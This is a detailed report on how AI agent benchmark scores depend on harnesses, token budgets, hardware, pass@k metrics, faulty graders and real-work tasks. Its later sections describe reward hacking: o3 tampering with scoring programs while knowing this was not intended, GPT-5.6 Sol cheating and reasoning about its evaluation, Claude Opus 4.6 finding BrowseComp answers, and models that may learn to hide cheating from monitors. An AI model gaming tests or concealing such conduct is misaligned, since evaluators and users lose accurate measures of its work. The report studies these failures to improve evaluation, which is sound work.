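| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's harness, which took it from behind GPT-5.2 to well ahead. Li and colleagues conclude that companies' models do best in their makers' own harnesses. GPT-5.2's gain is weak support for this, because 1.3 points on ten projects could easily be luck. MiniMax M2 and GLM-4.6, which other companies built, also did best in Anthropic's harness. The harness may simply be a good one, or the developers of these two models may have trained them to work with it.

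WeaveBench, which has 114 tasks that mix command-line work with operating a desktop, provides clearer evidence. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reprints WeaveBench's official results for two models in four harnesses.

| Harness | Maker | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | Neither | 35.1% | 33.3% |
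| Hermes Agent | Neither | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Each model completed more than twice as many tasks in its maker's harness as in the rival's. The difference is smaller with partial credit. Opus averaged 0.53 out of 1 in Claude Code and 0.38 in Codex, where it often did part of the work but didn't finish.

### How much a harness can add

A small model can score much higher with a good harness than with a basic one. In *WebChallenger*, Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026) tested GLM-4-32B, an open model, on 165 WebArena tasks. It completed 19.4% of them with a minimal harness and 58.8% with the WebChallenger harness. Replacing GLM-4-32B with GPT-5 in the WebChallenger harness added only 9.9 points.

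WebChallenger splits each page into sections and gives the model a one-sentence summary of each. The model picks the relevant sections, extracts the details it needs and writes a short summary to work from. The harness also combines common sequences of clicks, so that filling in a form counts as one action. Before the test, a program clicks through each website and saves a map of its pages and menus.

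That last step gives the agent a head start over one that has never seen the site. To find out how much it helped, Hwang and colleagues removed each part in turn:

| Version | Tasks completed | Average steps | Total tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full harness | 58.8% | 7.2 | 47.0 million |
| Without the saved map | 51.2% | 7.3 | 48.1 million |
| Without combined actions | 49.1% | 9.9 | 64.9 million |
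| Without the section-by-section reading | 41.2% | 11.3 | 36.0 million |

Even without the map, the agent did far better than with the minimal harness, so exploration explains only a small part of the gain. Reading by section helped most. It used more tokens overall, but it replaced prompts averaging about 8,800 tokens with many shorter ones averaging under 2,000, which a small model handles better. A stronger model would probably gain less from this, but the paper gives no WebArena score for GPT-5 in the minimal harness.

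Ma and colleagues designed their own harness, LongHorizon-Harness, for long tasks. A manager chooses the next piece of work, an executor does it starting from an empty context window, and an auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. Only what the auditor confirms goes into the record that the manager uses for the next round. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus succeeded on 51.8% of WeaveBench tasks in plain Claude Code and 80.7% when it filled all three roles in LongHorizon-Harness.

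The gain on WeaveBench came with 2.3 times as many tokens, so it combines the effects of a better harness and a larger budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the new harness raised success from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens, which is better evidence that the design helps. Whether the harness saves tokens may depend on the model. On WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, it tripled Qwen's token use but cut Opus 4.7's by a third, perhaps because Opus needed fewer repairs.

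Ma and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, report that Qwen scored 51.8% in plain Claude Code. The official score for Opus 4.7 in the same harness is 41.2%. They say the two sets of results are not a matched comparison, because they gave the agent administrator rights on the test machine, while the official runs used an ordinary account. A reader who saw only the model, harness and score would not know about this difference.

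### Tokens, steps and reasoning effort

An agent may run out of tokens on a task it could have completed with a larger budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using six Claude and GPT models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When a run's record grew too long, the model summarised the older part. Agents could also submit an answer, think again and submit another.

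Scores kept rising well past the usual token budgets on Terminal-Bench 2.0, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its work, for instance by running a program.

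Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget affects them first. AISI compared the cheapest successful run on each of 289 cybersecurity and software tasks with the task's human completion time. Token use rose roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task 60 times as long would need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task millions, which is a steeper rise than its formula gives. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

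A larger token budget lengthens a model's measured time horizon. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the 80% time horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, which equals about 13 months of progress at the rate AISI had estimated with the smaller budget, one doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

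These curves may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because they count the tokens an agent had used when it succeeded in a run with a large budget. An agent told it had only 2.5 million tokens might plan differently and do more with them. In a test with real money at stake, few people would give every task 50 million tokens.

AISI says that until recently, extra budget mostly added cost because models got stuck. It says this changed in cybersecurity in November 2025, and the newest models have since made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that returns still diminish and that models from every release period it examined eventually reached a plateau. Models trained with more computing power also scored higher at any given budget. The paper estimates that a model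 trained with a tenth of the computing power would need about 25 times as much computing power during use to make up for it.

Step limits have the same effect on web agents. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, allowed its three agents 20, 25 and 30 steps per task. These limits suit short tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81 steps on the long web tasks in *Odysseys*. A 30-step limit would have stopped most of those runs early.

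Another way to use more tokens is to let the model reason longer before each action. HAL compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes more reasoning as "reducing accuracy" in most cases, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If the setting made no difference, accuracy would still fall about as often as it rose, by chance. The higher setting was also modest for the Claude models, at 4,096 tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 per call. HAL's result shows that a little more reasoning didn't reliably help the models of 2025, but it is weaker evidence about current models at their highest settings.

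Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy either. HAL plotted accuracy against cost on each benchmark and marked the agents that no cheaper agent, or mixture of agents, could match. The most expensive agent was among them on only one of nine benchmarks. On a test of scientific data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

Kapoor and colleagues also report a ninefold cost difference on Online-Mind2Web between two agents whose accuracy was within two points. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser Use's harness cost $1,577. The team presents this as an effect of the harness, but the agents also used different models with different prices per token. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on this test because it expected a bill of about $20,000.

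### The computer and the connection to the model

Agents that write software also need memory and processor time, and testers rarely report how much they provided. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment from February 2026 that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, keeping the harness and tasks the same. The model scored six percentage points higher with no limit on resources than with the benchmark's recommended amounts as a strict limit.

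Under the strict limit, the system shut down a task's container (its isolated workspace) if it used too much memory even for an instant. Such faults ended 5.8% of runs at the strict limit and 2.1% when Anthropic allowed three times the recommended resources. The success rate hardly changed between these two levels because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway.

When the agent had more than three times the recommended computing resources, success rose by almost four points while faults fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources also let the agent succeed in new ways. In one statistics task, some models first installed a large collection of standard software. When memory was limited, the installation crashed before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch, which needed much less memory. The amount of memory therefore helped determine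 which models' approaches worked.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust gaps of less than three points between agents unless the testers document and match their set-ups. It has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, though Anthropic hasn't measured this properly.

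Outside testers usually reach a model over the internet, through its developer or another company that hosts it, and faults along the way can lower its score. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests when busy. With another host, the service relaying the requests did not pass on the reasoning effort setting correctly, so a model performed the same at low, medium and high. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own interface and a standard one. New models are most at risk, because testers are in the greatest hurry while hosts are still fixing faults.

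### One try, any try and every try

Suppose an agent has several independent tries at a task and a 70% chance of success on each. Testers can report three different numbers:

- One-try success, often written pass@1, is the chance that a single run succeeds, here 70%.
- Success in any of k tries, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one succeeds. For four tries it is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%.
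- Success in all of k tries, written pass^k, is the chance that none fails. For four tries it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

The same agent can look almost perfect or quite unreliable, depending on whether the score requires at least one success in k attempts (any-of-k) or success in every attempt (all-of-k). Any-of-k is relevant if something, such as a program that checks proofs, can easily pick out the successful attempt. All-of-k is more relevant for an agent that issues refunds every day, where each failure costs somebody money.

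These formulas can't convert a benchmark's average into the other two numbers, because tasks differ. The table compares two agents that both average 70%.

| | Agent with a 70% chance on every task | Agent that always does 70% of tasks and never the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One try | 70% | 70% |
| Any of four tries | 99% | 70% |
| All of four tries | 24% | 70% |

Real agents fall between these extremes. In METR's data, repeated runs of a task mostly had the same outcome, which is closer to the second agent. To find out where an agent falls, testers have to run each task several times. If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs of one task, there are 210 ways to choose four of those runs, and 35 of them contain only successes. The estimated chance that four runs all succeed is therefore 35 ÷ 210, or about 17%. The benchmark's figure is the average of these estimates over many tasks.

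Labels such as "Pass@2" are not standard. In *AgencyBench*, "Pass@2" means that the agent succeeded within two rounds of feedback, in which a simulated user tells it which criteria it has failed and why. GPT-5.2's score rose from 28.1% after one round to 53.1% after two, while DeepSeek V3.2's stayed at 9.4%. This measures how well an agent uses criticism, which it would not receive in independent attempts.

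McFadyen and colleagues' large-budget tests also involve repeated tries. In one version, the harness told the agent whether each answer was correct and let it continue until it succeeded, up to 999 submissions. This score is partly an any-of-k score, and a user without an answer key could not reproduce it. In the other version, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, but knowing whether an answer was correct mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software test. They also found that splitting a budget among separate attempts worked best on question-answering tests and worst where an agent builds up work in an environment, since each new attempt has to start over.

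A harness that uses more tokens should be compared with repeated runs of a plain one. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 51.8% of WeaveBench in plain Claude Code, while LongHorizon-Harness reached 80.7% with 2.3 times the tokens. If two plain runs were independent and a perfect checker chose the better result for each task, the rate would be 1 − 0.482², or 77%, with twice the tokens. The real rate would be lower, because an agent tends to fail the same tasks again and no perfect checker exists. Running the plain harness twice would still help show how much of the gain came from LongHorizon-Harness's design rather than the extra tokens.

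Even the one-try score varies between runs of the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each task they counted. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

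If two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Two equally good agents would then often score two points apart, and occasionally four. Averaging five complete runs for each agent would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to just under one point. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise, and most papers report a single run.

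AISI reports that newer models generally succeed more consistently than their predecessors but do worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. A company that replaces the model in a working system could therefore find that some routine jobs start to fail, even though the new model scores higher on every benchmark the company checked.

### A common harness or a tuned one

Evaluators disagree about whether to give every model the same harness. Epoch AI found that changing the harness altered SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers a standard, simple harness usually sufficient for comparing models. If testers adapt the harness to each model, they may tune it to the test, and nobody can tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models. Others can also rerun a test more easily if its harness is simple and public.

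The objection to a common harness is that no harness treats all models alike. On WeaveBench, Opus 4.7 scored far higher than GPT-5.5 when both ran in Claude Code, and the reverse was true in Codex. The two models scored close together in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which belong to neither model's maker, but both scored lower in each of these than in their own makers' harnesses. A common harness can therefore make a comparison look fair while understating what both models can do.

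Tuned harnesses make it hard to compare models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, lists two agents that complete more than 71% of WebArena tasks, one with Gemini 3 Pro and one with GPT-5. It treats these as results for the model and harness together, because both harnesses add specialised search, memory and ways of locating things on the page. The scores show that this level of performance is possible, but not which model is better, since one team may have spent more time on its harness. A developer that tests its own model also has months of experience with it that an outsider lacks.

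The better choice of harness and budget depends on what the score is for. A researcher testing whether a new training method worked should keep both fixed. A company choosing an agent to buy should test the complete products, at a price it would pay. Tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking are more informative with a tuned harness and a large budget, because a determined attacker would use both. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and describe their results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

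METR compromises by picking a harness for each model but following the same procedure every time. The result still depends on which harnesses METR tries and how much effort it puts into each. Comparing each model in its maker's product avoids choosing a harness. In that comparison on WeaveBench, Opus 4.7 scores 41.2% and GPT-5.5 scores 35.1%, but the gap is only seven tasks out of 114, too small to show which combination of model and product is better.

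## How runs are graded, and how grading fails

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are seven tasks apart out of 114 on WeaveBench. Grading mistakes alone could produce that gap if the grader passed four failed runs by one agent and rejected three good runs by the other. Audits have found much higher error rates in well-known tests, and some agents gain points by exploiting the errors.

### Four kinds of grader

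A program that checks the final state of the environment suits tasks that leave a definite record, such as a booking or an edited file. It takes few resources to run and gives the same end state the same grade every time. But it can grade a run wrongly if its author did not foresee every acceptable result. If two flights tie for the cheapest and the program expects one particular flight number, an agent that books the other one fails. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend accepting every correct end state and also checking things the agent should have left alone. Without the second check, an agent that booked the right flight would pass even if it also cancelled someone else's booking.

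Partial credit for milestones suits long tasks that few agents finish, because it separates an agent that got nowhere from one that nearly succeeded. But it also rewards work that may be worthless unless the task is completed. An agent that finds the flight, chooses a seat, enters the passenger's details and stops at the payment page might earn most of the marks without buying the ticket. Milestones are also tied to a particular route, so an agent that takes a sensible shortcut can lose marks for skipping steps it didn't need.

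A model can judge answers that a program can't easily compare with a reference, such as a travel plan or a summary. But it may accept an agent's claims too readily, and even the better judge on Online-Mind2Web disagreed with people on about one run in seven. Some testers have several judges vote. *Surfer 2* (2025), a developer's report on its own web agent, describes grading WebArena runs by checking the final page and its address and taking a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. A vote can't correct a mistake that all the judges make, and five copies of one model are far from independent. If they were independent and each was wrong 15% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

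Human review is best for work whose quality depends on the people who will use it, such as documentation or code that others must maintain. But it is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree, sometimes about work that other experts have already accepted.

### The agent that did nothing

Zhu and colleagues turned their advice into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its two main criteria are that an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure, and that the grader passes a run only if the agent completed the task. The checklist also covers how openly the test's creators report its weaknesses.

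The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their graders, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

On the airline tasks in TAU-bench, the customer-service test, an agent that returned empty replies scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. In 38% of these tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database has not changed. Empty replies also leave the database unchanged, so they pass these tasks.

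Including such tasks is reasonable, since a good agent has to know when to refuse, but the grader gives an agent that does nothing the same credit as one that refuses. Only 6% of TAU-bench's retail tasks are impossible in this way, so the same do-nothing agent would score poorly there. Testers can easily expose the problem by running a do-nothing agent and publishing its score beside the others.

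Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of faults in several other tests:

| Test | Fault | Effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena | The grader overlooks irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| KernelBench (fast code for graphics processors) | The checks vary the numbers in the data but not its size or layout | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents can tamper with the tests | Up to 100% without solving anything |
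| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader counts some attacks that never took effect | 32.5% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Real websites changed after the test's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

The OSWorld figure looks high. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which is also 28%, so the agent could have lost that much only if it would otherwise have solved all 13.

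### Repairs, and what they left

Zhu and colleagues corrected the check that had inflated scores on CVE-Bench. They also closed a separate shortcut, which lowered success rates by another 10%. OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, came out in the same month as their paper.

WebArena also has a corrected edition, WebArena-Verified, from the software company ServiceNow. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), ServiceNow audited the tasks and reference answers, added version numbers to the data and replaced the graders with deterministic ones, which always give the same run the same verdict. The new graders don't use a model judge, so a judge's mistake should no longer let an empty reply pass.

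One of the new graders looks for a particular request from the browser to the website. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that an agent could fail this check despite making exactly the right change, if it used the site's programming interface (a direct connection for software) instead of its pages. The researchers therefore used the corrected instructions but checked the agent's answer or the resulting state of the site, and limited their main comparison to 581 single-site tasks.

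*Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of the 812 WebArena-Verified tasks, because the other 23 need a copy of Wikipedia that the researchers could not download. Two papers can therefore both report results based on WebArena-Verified while using different tasks and graders.

The older graders still matter because many published scores come from them. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review all 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena, divide them into subgoals and check the agents' progress after every action. The reviewers found a consistent gap between the agents' measured performance and what they saw the agents do.

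### When nearly a third of the tasks are broken

Coding benchmarks usually grade an agent's code by running it against tests that the original programmers wrote. These tests can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes both problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

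An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI had these checked in two reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

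In many of the broken tasks, correct solutions fail because the tests check for details that aren't in the instructions, such as a specific way of implementing a feature. Others have misleading instructions, or tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The engineers identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

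If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Some of these passes probably came from tests that check too little. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, or known it from seeing the original code in training. A high score on a faulty benchmark can therefore be evidence of contamination, but it isn't proof.

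Epoch AI estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, while OpenAI concluded that the test no longer gives a meaningful signal about models' programming ability. The two judgments differ partly because OpenAI's also takes contamination into account. Even a small share of flawed tasks becomes important as scores rise. If 7% of tasks are impossible and a model scores 90%, the impossible tasks account for 7 of the 10 percentage points it misses.

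### Code that passes but isn't ready to use

Even a sound test can fail to check everything a user needs. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic grading with a fuller review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and its code passed them in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

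METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that a project could accept none of them without substantial further work. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission usable. This is about a third of the time the original developer took to do the whole task, so the agent's work was still valuable. The estimate is rough, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept). Both projects also have stricter standards than most.

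The 38% is not far below what the model's time horizon of about an hour would predict for tasks of this length, so the tasks were not unusually hard for it when judged by tests alone.

METR later asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their reviews. To measure that inconsistency, METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR divided the agents' approval rates by this figure, so an agent with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

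Some of the rejected changes had untidy code, but others broke other code or did not solve the problem. The agents had only one try, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the work. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and better instructions might remove some of the faults. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the share of changes rejected may be quite different for current agents.

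### Cheating in METR's tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking in 0.7% of its HCAST runs, for instance by tampering with the scoring program instead of solving the problem. The rate was more than 43 times as high on the machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench, and o3 cheated in every run of one of these tasks.

One possible reason is that agents working on RE-Bench could see the whole scoring program, which made a loophole easier to find and may have led them to look for one. The tasks were also harder and used a different harness.

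A misunderstanding of the task does not explain all of this. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. Instructions didn't help much. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces figures from METR's experiment on one task, in which o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions and 19 of 20 when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. That difference is too small to show that the added request increased cheating. When METR presented the task as research with real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

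Human testers did much less of this, though METR's bonuses gave them a reason to cheat too. METR knows of only one who exploited a task the way the models did. On rare occasions, others cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

Counts of reward hacking are probably too low. METR looked for it in one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the records. Together the two methods found five cases, but the score inspection missed two of them and the model missed one, so both presumably missed others as well. Reviewers also have to decide what counts. In some runs, o3 wrongly assumed that the answers were available and tried to read them. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, but acknowledges that it is unclear whether they were cheating.

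### Three time horizons for one model

METR normally rescores a run as a failure once its reviewers confirm that the agent cheated. This affected few of o3's runs on HCAST. A year later, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. The result of that evaluation depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

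| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs as successes gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval becomes so wide. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent could not have done the task honestly, which is sometimes false.

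METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is sensible, but METR's own test contributed little to it. METR also thinks that the harness's instructions and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate, like a score, depends partly on the set-up.

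The better solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. This shows what the agent can do without the loophole, but it takes time, and repeating a task that lasts many hours is also expensive.

### Answers on the web and a model that recognised its test

Agents that can search the web may come across the answers. In the comparison on 18 software tasks, METR excluded several runs because the agent had found the original developer's solution online. The agent may not have been trying to cheat, since programmers routinely look for existing code.

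BrowseComp is especially exposed to this problem because the whole task is searching the web. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp as a test and obtained answers to it. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists the corrections Anthropic made after an improved check found cases the original one had missed. It made the same corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

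| Model | Original score | Corrected score | Newly flagged answers | Correct after a rerun with the leaks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Not rerun; counted as wrong |
| Opus 4.6, team of agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Not rerun; counted as wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, team of agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | 5 |

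The flagged answers include every kind of unintended solution, not only cases in which the model recognised the test. Each correction was less than one percentage point because BrowseComp has more than a thousand questions. The corrections hardly change the estimate of either model's ability, but a correction of 0.7 points is as large as the gap between the two best single models in OpenAI's September table.

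The reruns also show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. Opus answered 8 of its 11 flagged questions correctly without access to the leaks, so counting all 11 as wrong would have understated its ability. Sonnet answered only 5 of 11 correctly, so the leaks had helped it more. If GPT-5.6 Sol resembles Opus in this respect, METR's 11.3 hours is too low, but the comparison is weak because web searches are quite different from long programming tasks.

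An agent can also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which matters most when the test is about safety. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation. Checking the final answers would not reveal this problem, because they may all be correct.

### Private tasks, blocked sites and reading the records

Keeping tasks private prevents their answers from spreading across the web. But every task passes through the computers of whoever runs the model, so for models with public weights, METR looks for a host that keeps no data. Privacy doesn't fix faults in the tasks themselves, and GPT-5.6 Sol found loopholes in a suite that is mostly private. Private tasks are also closed to outside auditors, whereas OpenAI could hire engineers to examine SWE-Bench Pro's public ones.

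Testers can also block websites that contain answers, but only the ones they know about, and new copies keep appearing. Anthropic had to extend its blocklist for BrowseComp after finding the additional leaks. A long blocklist might remove pages that an agent needs to solve the task legitimately, and testers who use different lists are giving slightly different tests.

Reading the records of runs can reveal cheating that no one expected. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. In an earlier trial, METR built a classifier that OpenAI ran on the reasoning from 2,752 of METR's requests to o3. OpenAI returned the 15 most suspicious examples and 10 others at random. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged examples contained reasoning about reward hacking.

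This arrangement depends on the developer letting outsiders see a model's full reasoning, and on the model writing down what it is doing. Some cheating is obvious from the text, but in other cases a reviewer needs to know the subject well to tell a clever solution from a trick.

Developers could train their models not to cheat, and there are signs of progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR warned in 2025 that such an improvement would need careful checking. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Either way, evaluators would find fewer cases. METR would prefer developers to fix each loophole, which is more work but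 doesn't reward concealment.

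## From test scores to real work

Benchmark tasks come with full instructions and a way to check the result, but much office work has neither. In 2026 OpenAI, Google, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published results for tasks taken from actual work. Agents did considerably worse on most of them than METR's time horizons would suggest. Part of the difference comes from how each group measures success and human time.

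### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the coding agents that the company's researchers use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the share of delegated tasks agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours. For tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

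OpenAI had described its approach in an earlier report, published in September with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent graded the tasks, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. Such exclusions can make the published success rate differ from the true one. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 45 fail and 15 are unclear, the published rate is 47% (40 of 85), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 55%.

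The two reports' rates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. The September report also counts successes that needed help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line clarification or a rescue, so the unaided rate of 35% probably excludes many tasks on which an agent did most of the work.

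In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to be reliable or to work alone, so the announcement is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks.

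Success depends heavily on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. That code has to be both fast and correct, and most agents also failed to achieve both in the first version of FrontierSWE.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

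### What researchers choose to delegate

Every agent in a benchmark gets the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose each day which tasks to give their agents. OpenAI has warned, EconoTimes reports, that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks they choose.

Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, and the success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If the researchers learn to delegate more monitoring, and it goes from a quarter of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 38.5% to 52% even though the agents have not improved.

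An agent's success rate can also stay flat or fall even as the agent improves, because people who trust it more may give it harder work. There is some evidence that Codex users outside OpenAI are delegating more ambitious tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. OpenAI's length bands only partly control for this shift to harder work, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

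OpenAI could separate the two effects by saving a sample of the March tasks, with the code as it stood then, and giving them to its newest agents. This would be expensive, and some tasks would depend on systems that no longer exist, but it would show how much the agents themselves had improved.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would have, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

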